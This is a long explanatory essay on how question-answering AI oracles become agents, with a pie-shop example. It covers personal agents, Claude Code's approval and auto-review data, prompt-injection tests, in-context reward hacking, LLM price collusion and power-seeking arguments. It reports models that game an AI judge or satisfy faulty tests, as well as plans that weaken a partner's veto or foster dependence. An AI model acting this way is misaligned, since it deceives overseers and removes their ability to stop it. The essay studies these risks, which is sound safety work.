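Gwern also gives a short proof that an AI that acts can always match one that only answers, because it can choose to only answer. Gwern notes that this assumes the system has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

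These points count against a tool with fixed data, but less clearly against a tool whose operator collects new data when it recommends doing so. The pie-shop owner tried a new price each week because the oracle recommended one, so the owner and the oracle together learned by acting, even though the oracle only answered questions. Relying on a person slowed that learning but didn't prevent it, so the argument again depends on speed. AlphaGo did its extra learning in simulated games, and a developer could train a system that way and still sell it as an adviser.

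Rewarding a system for its effects on people can be very profitable, though. YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video a user would watch with one that learned from the later effects of its recommendations. Gwern quotes the lead researcher calling this the site's largest improvement from a single launch in two years, because it could "lead the users toward a different state". Bengio and colleagues propose consequence-invariant training, which would forbid this change, so a company that followed their rule would have had to give up the gain.

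### From copying and pasting to personal agents

Someone who copies answers out of a chatbot still does all seven of the operator's jobs, from setting the aim to deciding when to stop. Since 2022, developers have moved most of these jobs into software.

| Arrangement | What software took over |
|---|---|
| ReAct (2022) | Carrying out searches and reporting the results back |
| AutoGPT (2023) | Framing, by dividing a broad aim into tasks |
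| Coding agents with approval prompts | Most of the choosing and carrying out, on the user's own computer |
| Automatic review (2026) | Checking individual actions |
| Proactive personal agents (2026) | Noticing that something needs doing |

ReAct, a method from researchers at Princeton and Google, works like the scaffold in the earlier example that looked up the first iPhone. AutoGPT was a free program in which a user typed a broad aim and OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote a list of tasks and worked through them, often repeating the same steps. By default it asked the user to authorise each command, but in "continuous mode" it ran commands without asking.

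Coding agents such as Claude Code began with a similar default and similar ways around it. OpenAI's Codex now offers a setting called Auto-review, which has a second agent give the final approval. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a wider shift among programmers, who increasingly rely on evidence the agent itself produces, such as passing tests and screenshots.

Personal agents can start a round without anyone asking a question. OpenAI's Dots browse the web, send email and buy things through whatever accounts a user connects. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with its rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*).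 The owner of such an agent may learn what question it acted on only by reading what it did.

### How long a task a model can finish

Removing the person only makes sense if the machine can finish the work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures this by a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. The best models then had a horizon of about 50 minutes, which had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By early 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, though Cotra (2026) gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that progress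 was still rapid but was becoming harder to measure.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data with more uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

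METR's longest horizons come from tasks whose answers a computer can check, and most work isn't like that. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures for real work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

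Even a model with a 12-hour horizon fails half of the tasks of that length, so a person or another system still has to find out which ones it failed.

### What users of Claude Code approve

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that people hand over more control as they get used to an agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and Claude's next stop.

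The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users were becoming more willing to let existing models run longer.

Anthropic attributes the rise in interruptions to a change in how users supervise. It says new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users watch and step in when something goes wrong. That may well be better supervision, since users can save their attention for when it is needed. But interruptions could also rise without anyone watching more closely, because new users can refuse an action at the prompt, which a count of interruptions would exclude, and experienced users may attempt harder tasks.

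Experienced users don't interrupt Claude in more than 90% of turns, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they correct Claude or add context in about 3% of turns.

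People are also less involved in more complex work. Among the agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Anthropic treats both figures as upper limits because its classifier sometimes mistakenly detected human involvement.

### Handing over the approvals

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. In August the company made automatic review the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Under automatic review, a second model, called a classifier, examines each action and blocks any that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row,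 or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Most commands are harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. To check whether they were reading, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who thought they were joining an ordinary coding study, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

| | Dangerous commands stopped |
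|---|---|
| Testers | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) |
| Automatic review | 937 of 1,053 (89%) |
| Testers only, missed by automatic review | 6 |

The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts. If a similar tester had worked alongside the classifier, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone.

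Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and reports that business users who adopt automatic review submit about 25% more code changes, though those users may have been more productive already. The testers were also working on somebody else's project, where a deleted database would not have hurt them. The study therefore compared the classifier with a bored reviewer. That may be fair to how people use the prompts, but it is little evidence of what an attentive reviewer could do.

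Users paid more attention to plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. A plan covers the aim and the approach, which users understand better than a shell command, and they see plans far less often. This fits the earlier finding that users make most of the planning decisions and few of the execution decisions.

Many users had already stopped approving actions, even though no classifier was reviewing them instead. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. Automatic review adds a check for these users, but it removes the human check for users who read every prompt.

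Anthropic also commissioned tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent will read. None of 720 attacks succeeded against its latest models when automatic review was on. The developer Simon Willison wrote that he would love to believe the company had solved the problem, but he had predicted a disaster involving coding agents for 2026 because they were so vulnerable to these attacks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

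### Agents that hire people

Software cannot yet do most physical work cheaply, so some agents hire people to do it. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, found 303 public listings in February 2026 on RentAHuman, the marketplace that supplied the courier in the earlier example. Ninety-nine of them had come through channels meant for software, but people can use those channels too, so this doesn't prove that an AI wrote them. Workers also could not tell whether their employer was an AI.

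The market was small compared with the publicity. Only 37 of the 303 listings were marked as completed, and in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing. The company has since moved on to larger trials, including a laundromat with an AI manager, according to its page at the start-up investor Y Combinator.

Andon Labs, a research start-up, has put agents in charge of whole businesses. Its San Francisco shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026 with human staff and a manager called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models. In August the shop dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reported that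 Luna gave warnings and then recommended the dismissal, but people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

The pie shop's usual division of work is reversed here. Luna does much of the framing and choosing, while people carry out the work and keep the power to stop it. But competition did not produce this arrangement. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose in the shop except marketing for Andon Labs. A month later, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) passed on a report that it had no customers and was losing money fast. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports better results for the company's café in Stockholm, but covers only the first two weeks. A business that survives on its owner's research budget can't show that AI managers outperform human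 ones.

The two companies do show that an agent can act in the world without a robot body. If competition favours AI managers, people could lose decision-making jobs long before they lose physical ones.

### When checking is the scarce part

Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of AI that acts, but expects the pressure to adopt it to remain. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives a more detailed account of where people might stay in the loop. It compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. More computing power keeps reducing the cost of automation, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of verification can fall. As machine output becomes abundant, people who can judge its quality become the scarce input.

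This could explain why chatbots, image generators and short pieces of AI-written code spread first, since users can judge the output in seconds. Software engineering still accounts for nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic sees from other companies. Code is easy to test, and Anthropic suggests that people in fields such as law, medicine and finance may be slower to trust agents because checking the agents' work takes much more effort.

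Firms will not necessarily pay for verification just because it is scarce. Suppose that in the ten-minute loop a good round earns a firm £10, one round in twenty goes wrong, and the person catches every bad one. With the person, the firm completes one round in ten minutes and earns an average of £9.50. Without the person, it completes ten rounds in that time and earns an average of £95 from the good ones, minus half the cost of a bad round. The firm does better without the person unless a bad round costs more than £171.

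The threshold depends on how much a mistake costs the firm, which may be much less than the total harm. If customers and strangers bear nine-tenths of the damage, the total has to exceed £1,710 before the firm wants the person back. Catalini and colleagues call this hidden cost a "Trojan Horse" externality, and argue that it makes unverified deployment rational for each firm even when it is bad for everyone. They favour liability rules that make firms pay for the harm. In the example, full liability would bring the threshold back to £171.

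A firm can also save the person's time without removing the person. If the person checks one round in ten, the average round takes 1.9 minutes and the loop runs about five times as fast as with full checking. If those rounds are chosen at random, the person sees only a tenth of the bad ones. But if software could pick a tenth that contained 89% of the bad rounds, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's classifier stopped, the person would see about nine times as many for the same effort. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends this general approach, with designers deciding where human judgement is most useful and planting errors to test whether people notice them.

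Catalini and colleagues doubt that AI can safely take over the checking, because a model and its checker may share the same blind spots. Anthropic's experiment doesn't settle this, because its testers saw commands that were clearly dangerous, while the worry is about dangers that neither model recognises.

They also expect the supply of human checkers to shrink. People learn to judge work by doing the simpler parts of it, which firms automate first. Each firm saves money by hiring fewer beginners, but this leaves fewer experts for all firms to hire later. Catalini and colleagues therefore regard today's human-in-the-loop arrangements as unstable, even though they think human verification is becoming more valuable.

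Some of the remaining human work would be taking responsibility for the result. Catalini and colleagues expect a growing market for accepting liability for what machines produce, and a patient may similarly want a doctor's signature so that someone is accountable. But a firm could keep someone on to sign without giving them enough time to check anything.

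## How much depends on the question: forecasts, plans and policies

A firm that wants a person only to sign off on decisions will ask its AI for a finished plan. If it asked only for facts, somebody would still have to work out what to do with them. Restricting what people may ask an oracle could therefore make it safer, but anyone can still build a plan from the answers to much more innocent questions.

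### From facts to programs

The pie-shop owner could ask an oracle for anything from a sales figure to a program that sets the shop's prices. Questions further down this table leave the owner less to do.

| Kind of question | Example | What passes to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | How many pies did we sell last week? | None of the seven jobs |
| Forecast | How many will we sell on Saturday? | None, though the forecast may influence sales |
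| Forecast given an action | What would profit be at £3? | Part of checking: working out what the action would lead to |
| Ranking of actions | Which of these four prices would make the most profit? | Choosing |
| Plan | What should we do over the next ten weeks to make the most profit? | The part of framing that consists of listing the options |
| Policy | What should we charge after any given week's sales? | Framing the later questions, and choosing in situations that haven't come up yet |
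| Program to run | Write software that reads the till and sets the price. | Carrying out and reporting back, and stopping too if nobody watches |

Forecasts of sales and profit are as useful to an owner who wants to feed people as to one who wants money. The owner's aim first affects the oracle's answer when it ranks the prices, because ranking requires a measure of success. The ranking ignores anything that measure leaves out.

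In a planning query, the operator asks which action or sequence of actions would bring about a stated result. The step from a ranking to a plan is easy to miss but probably matters more. An owner who lists four prices knows what the options are, but if the owner asks for the best way to raise profit, the oracle chooses the options and might consider a cheaper filling or a complaint to the council about the rival's shop sign.

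A policy query asks for a rule or program that covers every situation that may arise. The user of a plan has a reason to ask again when the plan goes wrong, but the user of a policy does not, because the rule already contains an answer.

### Building a policy out of forecasts

Suppose the oracle's developers allow only questions about facts and forecasts, including forecasts of what an action would lead to. The owner can still get a plan by asking for the expected profit at each price and charging the price with the highest forecast profit.

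In symbols, let *h* be the history of past prices and sales, and let F(*h*, *a*) be the profit that the predictor expects if the owner takes action *a* after that history. The owner follows the rule

π(*h*) = the action *a* with the largest F(*h*, *a*)

The predictor supplies F, and the owner only has to find the largest number in a list. After each round, the owner adds the action and its result to *h* and asks again. π gives an action for every possible history, so it is a policy, even though the owner never asked for a policy.

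A predictor uses a very simple model of the pie shop, in which 400 people a week would take a free pie and each extra pound on the price turns away the same number of them. It starts with a guess that each pound turns away 100 people, then estimates the number from the latest week's sales. Each Monday the owner asks for the expected profit at four prices. This time the rival opens in the second week.

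| Week | Forecast at £2 | At £2.50 | At £3 | At £3.50 | Owner charges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £200 | £225 | £200 | £125 | £2.50 | 200 pies, £300 |
| 2 (rival opens) | £240 | £300 | £320 | £300 | £3 | 100 pies, £200 |
| 3 | £200 | £225 | £200 | £125 | £2.50 | 150 pies, £225 |

The first guess overestimated how many people a higher price would turn away. Each extra pound turned away only 80, and with that correction £3 came out best in the forecasts. Then the rival opened, the number rose to 100, and £2.50 came out best again. The owner used these forecasts to raise the price and later cut it, without ever asking what to do.

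All three weeks follow from one formula. If the shop sold *q* pies at a price of *p* pounds last week, the next price is

0.5 + 200*p* / (400 − *q*)

After 200 pies at £2.50, the formula gives 0.5 + 500/200 = £3, and after 100 pies at £3, 0.5 + 600/300 = £2.50. An oracle that answered policy queries could have printed the formula on the first day, and the owner would have charged the same prices. But without seeing forecasts along the way, the owner would have had less chance of noticing a strange one.

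The construction needs forecasts for this owner's shop. If most shops that charge £3.50 are in railway stations, their profits are a poor guide to this shop's. The rule also uses forecasts for only one week ahead. The owner could ask about whole sequences of prices instead, but four prices over 30 weeks make about a billion billion sequences (4³⁰), far too many to ask about one by one.

### Karnofsky's pseudocode and Tallinn's main loop

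Karnofsky had written out nearly the same procedure in a 2011 exchange with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who created Skype. He meant it as a sketch of a tool, a far more capable Google Maps. In simplified form it runs:

```
work out a scoring rule from the user's request
for each possible action:
    predict the outcome from the data
    score the outcome
report the action with the highest score
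```

Everything except the prediction could be a few lines of ordinary code. Tallinn asked whether it would be trivial to go further and add a main loop that used the predictor to maximise an explicit goal. Karnofsky answered that it probably would be, but he was unsure how much such a program could achieve by sending packets of data, compared with an able-bodied person with plenty of money. Being limited to sending data matters much less in 2026, when personal agents can send email, buy things and hire people.

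If Tallinn was right, the predictor can stay unchanged while the loop around it becomes an agent. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* gives a reason to think the loop is less simple than it looks. He counted prediction as only one of four parts whose workings the pseudocode leaves unexplained. The others are understanding what the user wants, finding a good plan and explaining it. Even Google Maps doesn't compare every possible route, and a general planner would need shortcuts too. Its answer would depend partly on which plans are easy to find with those shortcuts.

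In the pie shop, the owner supplied three of the four parts by asking about profit, listing the prices and reading the table. Nobody could do the same for a new drug, because the hard part is thinking of the molecule. So forecasts are enough in principle, but an operator who can ask only for forecasts has more work when good options are hard to find. A scaffold can reduce that work by having a language model suggest options.

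### The cost of choosing the best-looking option

An owner who picks the idea with the highest forecast will usually make less than forecast, even when the forecasts are unbiased. Suppose the owner has 20 ideas, each of which would make £300 a week. The forecasts have random errors with a standard deviation of £10, so about two-thirds of them fall within £10 of the true figure. The highest of 20 such errors averages 1.87 standard deviations, so on average the owner expects about £319 and gets £300. With 1,000 ideas, the highest error averages 3.24 standard deviations, and the owner expects about £332.

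*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) calls this effect the "optimizer's curse" and credits Smith and Winkler (2006). Experimenters call it the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes different ways of measuring it. One compares the winner's estimate with the winner's own true value, and another compares it with the value of the truly best option. In the example, both give £19 because all the ideas are equally good.

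An owner who expects £319 and gets £300 is only disappointed, but loses money when the ideas would make different amounts. Suppose the usual price makes £300 for certain, while each new idea would make only £290, with the same errors in the forecasts. A single new idea will look better than the usual price 16% of the time. With 20 new ideas, at least one will look better 97% of the time, so the owner will nearly always switch to something worse.

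The error can also lie in what the predictor forecasts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) discusses a system that predicts what cameras will show. If people always took the action whose forecast showed the most happy humans, they could end up with humans who only looked happy on camera. The forecast would be accurate, but the search would have selected an action that made the footage misleading.

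A similar problem arises when a language model writes many answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), the true quality of the chosen answer typically rises and then falls as the number of candidates grows. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that an imperfect score need not cause a fall. A scorer that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, but errors that favour bad answers over good ones can cause quality to fall.

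A predictor can correct for its errors by pulling extreme estimates back towards the average. If 20 ideas are equally good, the ideal correction would give them all the same forecast. Scientist AI, which averages over many theories, is meant to correct itself in roughly this way. The correction works only if the predictor is right about how large its errors are. A search through thousands of options is likely to find cases where it is wrong.

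### Language models in a loop

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes an experiment very similar to the pie shop example. A language model set a product's price for 300 rounds, with no memory between calls. In each round, software gave the model the product's cost, the results of the last 100 rounds and its notes from the previous round. The model then wrote new notes and chose a price. It never saw the formula for demand.

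As the only seller, OpenAI's GPT-4 came close to the best price within 100 rounds in all three runs. From then on, it earned 99% of the maximum profit in 96% of rounds. None of the four other models the researchers tried settled on the best price, so a loop can't make up for a weak enough model. In a further test, GPT-4 found the best price in all 12 runs with its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers wiped them after each round. It still had the sales record in those runs, so the notes must have contributed something more, perhaps a plan for what to try next.

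The researchers then put two sellers in competition, each with its own GPT-4. The two models could communicate only through their prices, and their instructions contained nothing about cooperating. Prices still settled above the competitive level. A repeat with GPT-5.2 in February 2026 gave an average price of 1.79. Full competition would give 1.47, and a single owner of both firms would charge 1.92.

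The wording of the request made a large difference to prices. Both versions of the instructions made long-run profit the top priority, but one also mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume, and the models that received it charged less. Prices rose when Fish and colleagues replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Since the model's weights never changed, these differences came from the text that went into the loop.

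The sellers' aim in that experiment really was profit, but when feedback measures the wrong thing, a loop can work towards the wrong goal. Pan and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models can exploit a flawed measure during use, which researchers call in-context reward hacking. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, explains that the model's parameters stay fixed while its outputs adapt to the feedback that builds up in its context.

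Wahi describes a working product in which an AI judge assessed a system's explanations of the defects it had found. A revision to the system's written instructions, which adopted vocabulary that the judge favoured, raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

*COBALT* (2026) gave coding models deliberately wrong test results. The models could not alter the tests, so the right response was to leave a correct program alone. Even the latest models often changed their code to satisfy the faulty tests. Training on examples with wrong feedback reduced the problem but did not remove it.

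Feedback can also fail to improve anything. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models on transcripts in which a call to a software tool had failed and returned an error message. All six became more likely to write the same call again. Their most likely output repeated it exactly on 19% of items, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect arose because the transcript contained the text of the call, and the models tended to copy it. Adding results to the history therefore turns forecasts or suggestions into a good policy only if the model can use those results.

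Training can create a slower feedback loop, in which users keep the outputs they like and developers train the next model on those outputs. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves that this is equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning (training by reward), even though nobody has written down a reward. The users' choices act as the reward, which could conflict with the model's safety training. An oracle trained this way would gradually adapt to what its users keep, whatever kind of question they asked.

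### Asking what a successful person would do

Hubinger and colleagues proposed a way to get useful work from a predictor without asking it for the best action. The operator describes a situation in which somebody has done the work well, and the predictor predicts what that person would have written. Instead of asking how to raise profit, the pie-shop owner might type the opening of a diary by someone whose shop did unusually well and let the predictor continue it. The answer should resemble what a sensible person would do, because the predictor is imitating people rather than searching through every possible action.

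The description has to be convincing. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title of a paper containing a full solution to the AI alignment problem, the model wrote that no single solution existed, which was a reasonable prediction of what such a paper would contain. When they changed the title to that of a technical report from a known research group, the model at least claimed to present a solution.

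Asking for a more impressive success can make the answer less trustworthy. Suppose 10 shop owners in 10,000 falsify their accounts, and they can report any profit they like. An honest owner has a 10% chance of raising profit by a fifth in a year, so about 999 do, and only 1% of the diaries that report such a rise come from cheats. Suppose also that an honest owner has a 1 in 10,000 chance of raising profit tenfold. Only about one will, so 91% of the diaries that report a tenfold rise come from cheats. An accurate predictor asked to continue one of those diaries will probably continue it as a cheat would.

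Hubinger and colleagues worry about a more serious version. If humans today are very unlikely to achieve a success, the predictor may infer that a dangerous AI wrote the text, and then predict what that AI would write. Asking for a document from the future, when such a success might be more likely, has the same problem, because powerful AIs may exist by then. They thought the most promising approach was to predict humans working in a world without such AIs, though this limits how impressive the results can be.

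The method also doesn't prevent a loop, because an operator can keep asking what the successful person would do next and then doing it. Bengio and colleagues note that users could unintentionally turn Scientist AI into an agent this way.

### A requested plan or an automated loop

An operator can get goal-seeking behaviour from an oracle by asking for a plan and following it, or by letting software ask it small questions in a loop. Bengio and colleagues designed Scientist AI to keep no memory between queries, partly to avoid such loops. They also warn that asking for an action plan could bring back the dangers of a reward-seeking system, because picking plans with a high probability could have much the same effect as maximising a reward. If a goal is hard to reach within the safety rules, the plan may rely on a loophole in them.

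Bengio and colleagues' own scheme for scientific research is a loop, though. The AI weighs competing theories and proposes experiments that should reduce its uncertainty, people run them, and the results become part of the data for the next round. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the whole arrangement is probably an agent whose goal is to gain information. Bengio and colleagues would screen the experiments with a guardrail and exclude any that tamper with the source of the data. They seem to object mainly to loops without such limits.

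In an online discussion of oracles, one participant argued that a scaffolded loop could easily produce dangerous agency, as could training by reward on long tasks. The same participant was much less worried about asking for a plan. Another participant found this view plausible but not certain.

The main argument against the loop is that it corrects its mistakes. Suppose a scheme has ten steps that each work 90% of the time. A fixed plan succeeds 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A loop that detects each failure and retries the step once succeeds 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). If somebody tries to stop the scheme, a loop may work around the interference as it would any other failure. A written plan can't react, and people can read all of it before they start.

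A person who approves a ten-step plan approves all ten steps at once. The oracle may also have selected the plan from millions of candidates, which makes it more likely that the plan is overrated. A person who approves each round of a loop sees only a small step, but also sees how the previous step turned out.

A policy can respond to interference in the same way as an automated loop, and that response is the main reason a loop with nobody approving the rounds looks riskier than a fixed plan. The pie shop's pricing formula reacts to the rival exactly as the weekly questions did, and software could apply it for years without asking the oracle anything. A rule that banned automated loops but allowed policy queries would achieve very little.

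Experiments could settle much of the disagreement. Researchers could have one model pursue the same aim through a plan, a policy and a loop, add obstacles such as an order to stop, and compare the harm. Testing the model's answers alone would not be enough. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) calls it an open empirical question whether a model's answers reveal how it will behave inside a scaffold, since the inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing may all differ between the two settings.

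Researchers also need a way to add up risk over many answers. If each of 50 answers raised the odds of harm by 5%, and the effects multiplied, the odds would end up about 11 times as high. Bengio and colleagues (2026) suggest setting a total risk budget for a limited period and letting each answer use up part of it. This works only if developers can establish how the separate risks combine, and if withholding an answer is the cautious choice. A loop that is halfway through changing a patient's medication can't just stop answering, so its designers would have to choose a safe fallback action.

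## Whether recommended plans contain subgoals nobody asked for

Some steps help with almost any aim, such as getting more money or making sure that nobody can call the plan off. If a pie-shop owner asks an oracle for a ten-week plan, the oracle might include such steps without being asked, even if it has no goals of its own, because plans that contain them succeed more often.

Researchers call such steps instrumentally convergent subgoals. Steve Omohundro described them in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists the usual candidates, including staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, gaining resources and information, and keeping options open. Bostrom claims that these subgoals would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals, and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them.

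In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects to the inference that an agent will pursue something because it would help with many of the agent's goals. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

This objection is much weaker when the query asks for a plan. If the owner asks which plan is most likely to achieve a stated result, the correct answer includes any step that makes the result more likely. Fairness counts only if the owner mentions it or the developers built it into the scoring. In this respect, an oracle with no values could give worse advice than an agent with decent values.

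### Dangerous plans without a dangerous planner

Rob Bensinger argued in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) that the danger lies in plans themselves, meaning any sequence of actions that pushes the world into a state that is hard enough to reach. He thought it was a mistake to blame the danger on something murky about agents. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of the Singularity Institute that Karnofsky criticised.

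Bensinger's example of a hard goal is a fast computer emulation of a human brain. If somebody picked a plan at random from all those that would achieve this, he expects that carrying it out would almost certainly kill everyone. He reasons that most successful plans for something so difficult would involve gathering as many resources as possible and eliminating threats, and that humans are both a resource and a threat. He accepts that some successful plans are safe, but thinks the vast majority are not. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar case that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had imagined earlier. Minsky's agent turned the whole planet, along with everyone on it, into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics.

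The share of successful plans that involve gathering vast resources depends heavily on how hard the goal is. Suppose 1% of all possible plans gather vast resources. For an easy goal, those plans might succeed 90% of the time and the rest 80%, so resource-gathering plans make up about 1% of the successful ones. For a very hard goal, resource-gathering plans might succeed once in a hundred tries and the rest once in a million, so resource-gathering plans make up 99% of the successful ones.

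Real oracles don't pick plans at random, though. Language models learn from human writing, and most human plans for growing a business don't involve eliminating anyone. Bensinger replies that a system can predict people without resembling them, just as a weather model doesn't resemble a cloud. He expects current methods to produce something closer to a random search than to a slightly unreliable human. A reader of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* on LessWrong objected that training favours simple solutions, so it doesn't sample evenly from all the solutions that work.

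### Plans that people will not want to stop

Stuart Armstrong varied the argument in *Tools versus agents* (2012), a response to Karnofsky. He imagined a plan that begins by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. An agent could start carrying it out at once, but a tool would never propose it, because the plan would fail when the people following it became suspicious after a death or two and stopped.

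But the same reasoning favours plans that people won't want to stop until it is too late. Armstrong concluded that a very capable planner would tend to recommend plans that people find seductive. He also pointed out that the AI is one of its users' resources. Most plans would work better with the AI overseeing them, so the plans with the best chance of success would have people keep coming back for more advice.

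Coming back with more questions is often good advice. After the rival opened, the owner who asked every week earned more than the one who had asked only once. An honest adviser would recommend further questions for that reason alone, so it is hard to tell a useful habit from a dependence that the search for successful plans has encouraged.

A comment under Armstrong's post pointed out that people's reactions could also improve the plans. A monstrous plan that the operators would refuse to carry out has little chance of success, so it won't reach the top of the list. This gives less protection if it is easier to make a plan look acceptable than to make it acceptable.

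### Three plans for a year's profit

Suppose the pie-shop owner has a business partner who can veto any plan at any time. The owner asks the oracle for the plan most likely to keep profit at £320 a week for a year. Three things could go wrong: the flour supply could fail, a rival could take the customers, or the partner could veto the plan. If we treat these risks as independent for simplicity, the chance of success is the product of the chances of avoiding each one.

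| Plan | Flour keeps coming | Customers stay | Partner lets it run | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bake good pies and charge £3 | 80% | 70% | 75% | 42% |
| Also buy up the local mill's flour and sell prepaid pie cards | 95% | 90% | 75% | 64% |
| Also change the partnership agreement so that a veto takes a year to come into force | 95% | 90% | 95% | 81% |

The owner asked only about profit, but the winning plan also leaves other bakers short of flour, ties up customers' money and makes the partner's veto useless. It would probably still win if the owner wanted to sell 320 cheap pies a week instead, because the owner would face the same three risks and the same extra steps would reduce them.

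The owner could also deal with the veto by settling the partner's worries before starting, or by signing all the contracts while the partner is on holiday. If each approach cut the chance of a veto to 10%, either plan would have a 77% chance of success. An oracle that ranked plans only by their chance of success would then rank avoiding the partner as highly as consulting them.

A partial remedy builds on Drexler's idea of scoring advice by its results if the client accepts it. The oracle could also score each plan as if nobody would stop it later. The last two plans in the table would then both score about 86%, and weakening the veto would gain nothing. The flour and the prepaid cards would still help, because they deal with risks other than being stopped. But the oracle would ignore the partner's likely objections and might recommend a plan that the partner will throw out in the second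 week.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version of the convergence argument. They consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. They define the agent's power in a state *s* as

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

R(*s*) is the reward for already being in *s*, and V\* is the most total reward the agent could collect from there. γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over many possible reward functions, and the fraction at the front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that can never leave its state has a power of 1/2, the average reward. An agent that can either stay where it is or move to a second state and remain there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger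 of two rewards.

Their main theorem concerns where the best policies end up. Suppose the pie shop can settle permanently into any of ten states, one of which is "closed", and we assign the states ten different values and then shuffle those values in every possible way. "Closed" has the highest value in a tenth of the shuffles, and in the rest the best policy keeps the shop open. In this sense, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. The same reasoning applies whenever one choice leads to a larger set of final states than another choice does, and the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one.

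The theorem is about agents, but it is also relevant to oracles. It describes the best policy for a stated goal, which is what a user requests in a policy query. A perfect oracle would answer with the same policy that a perfect agent would follow.

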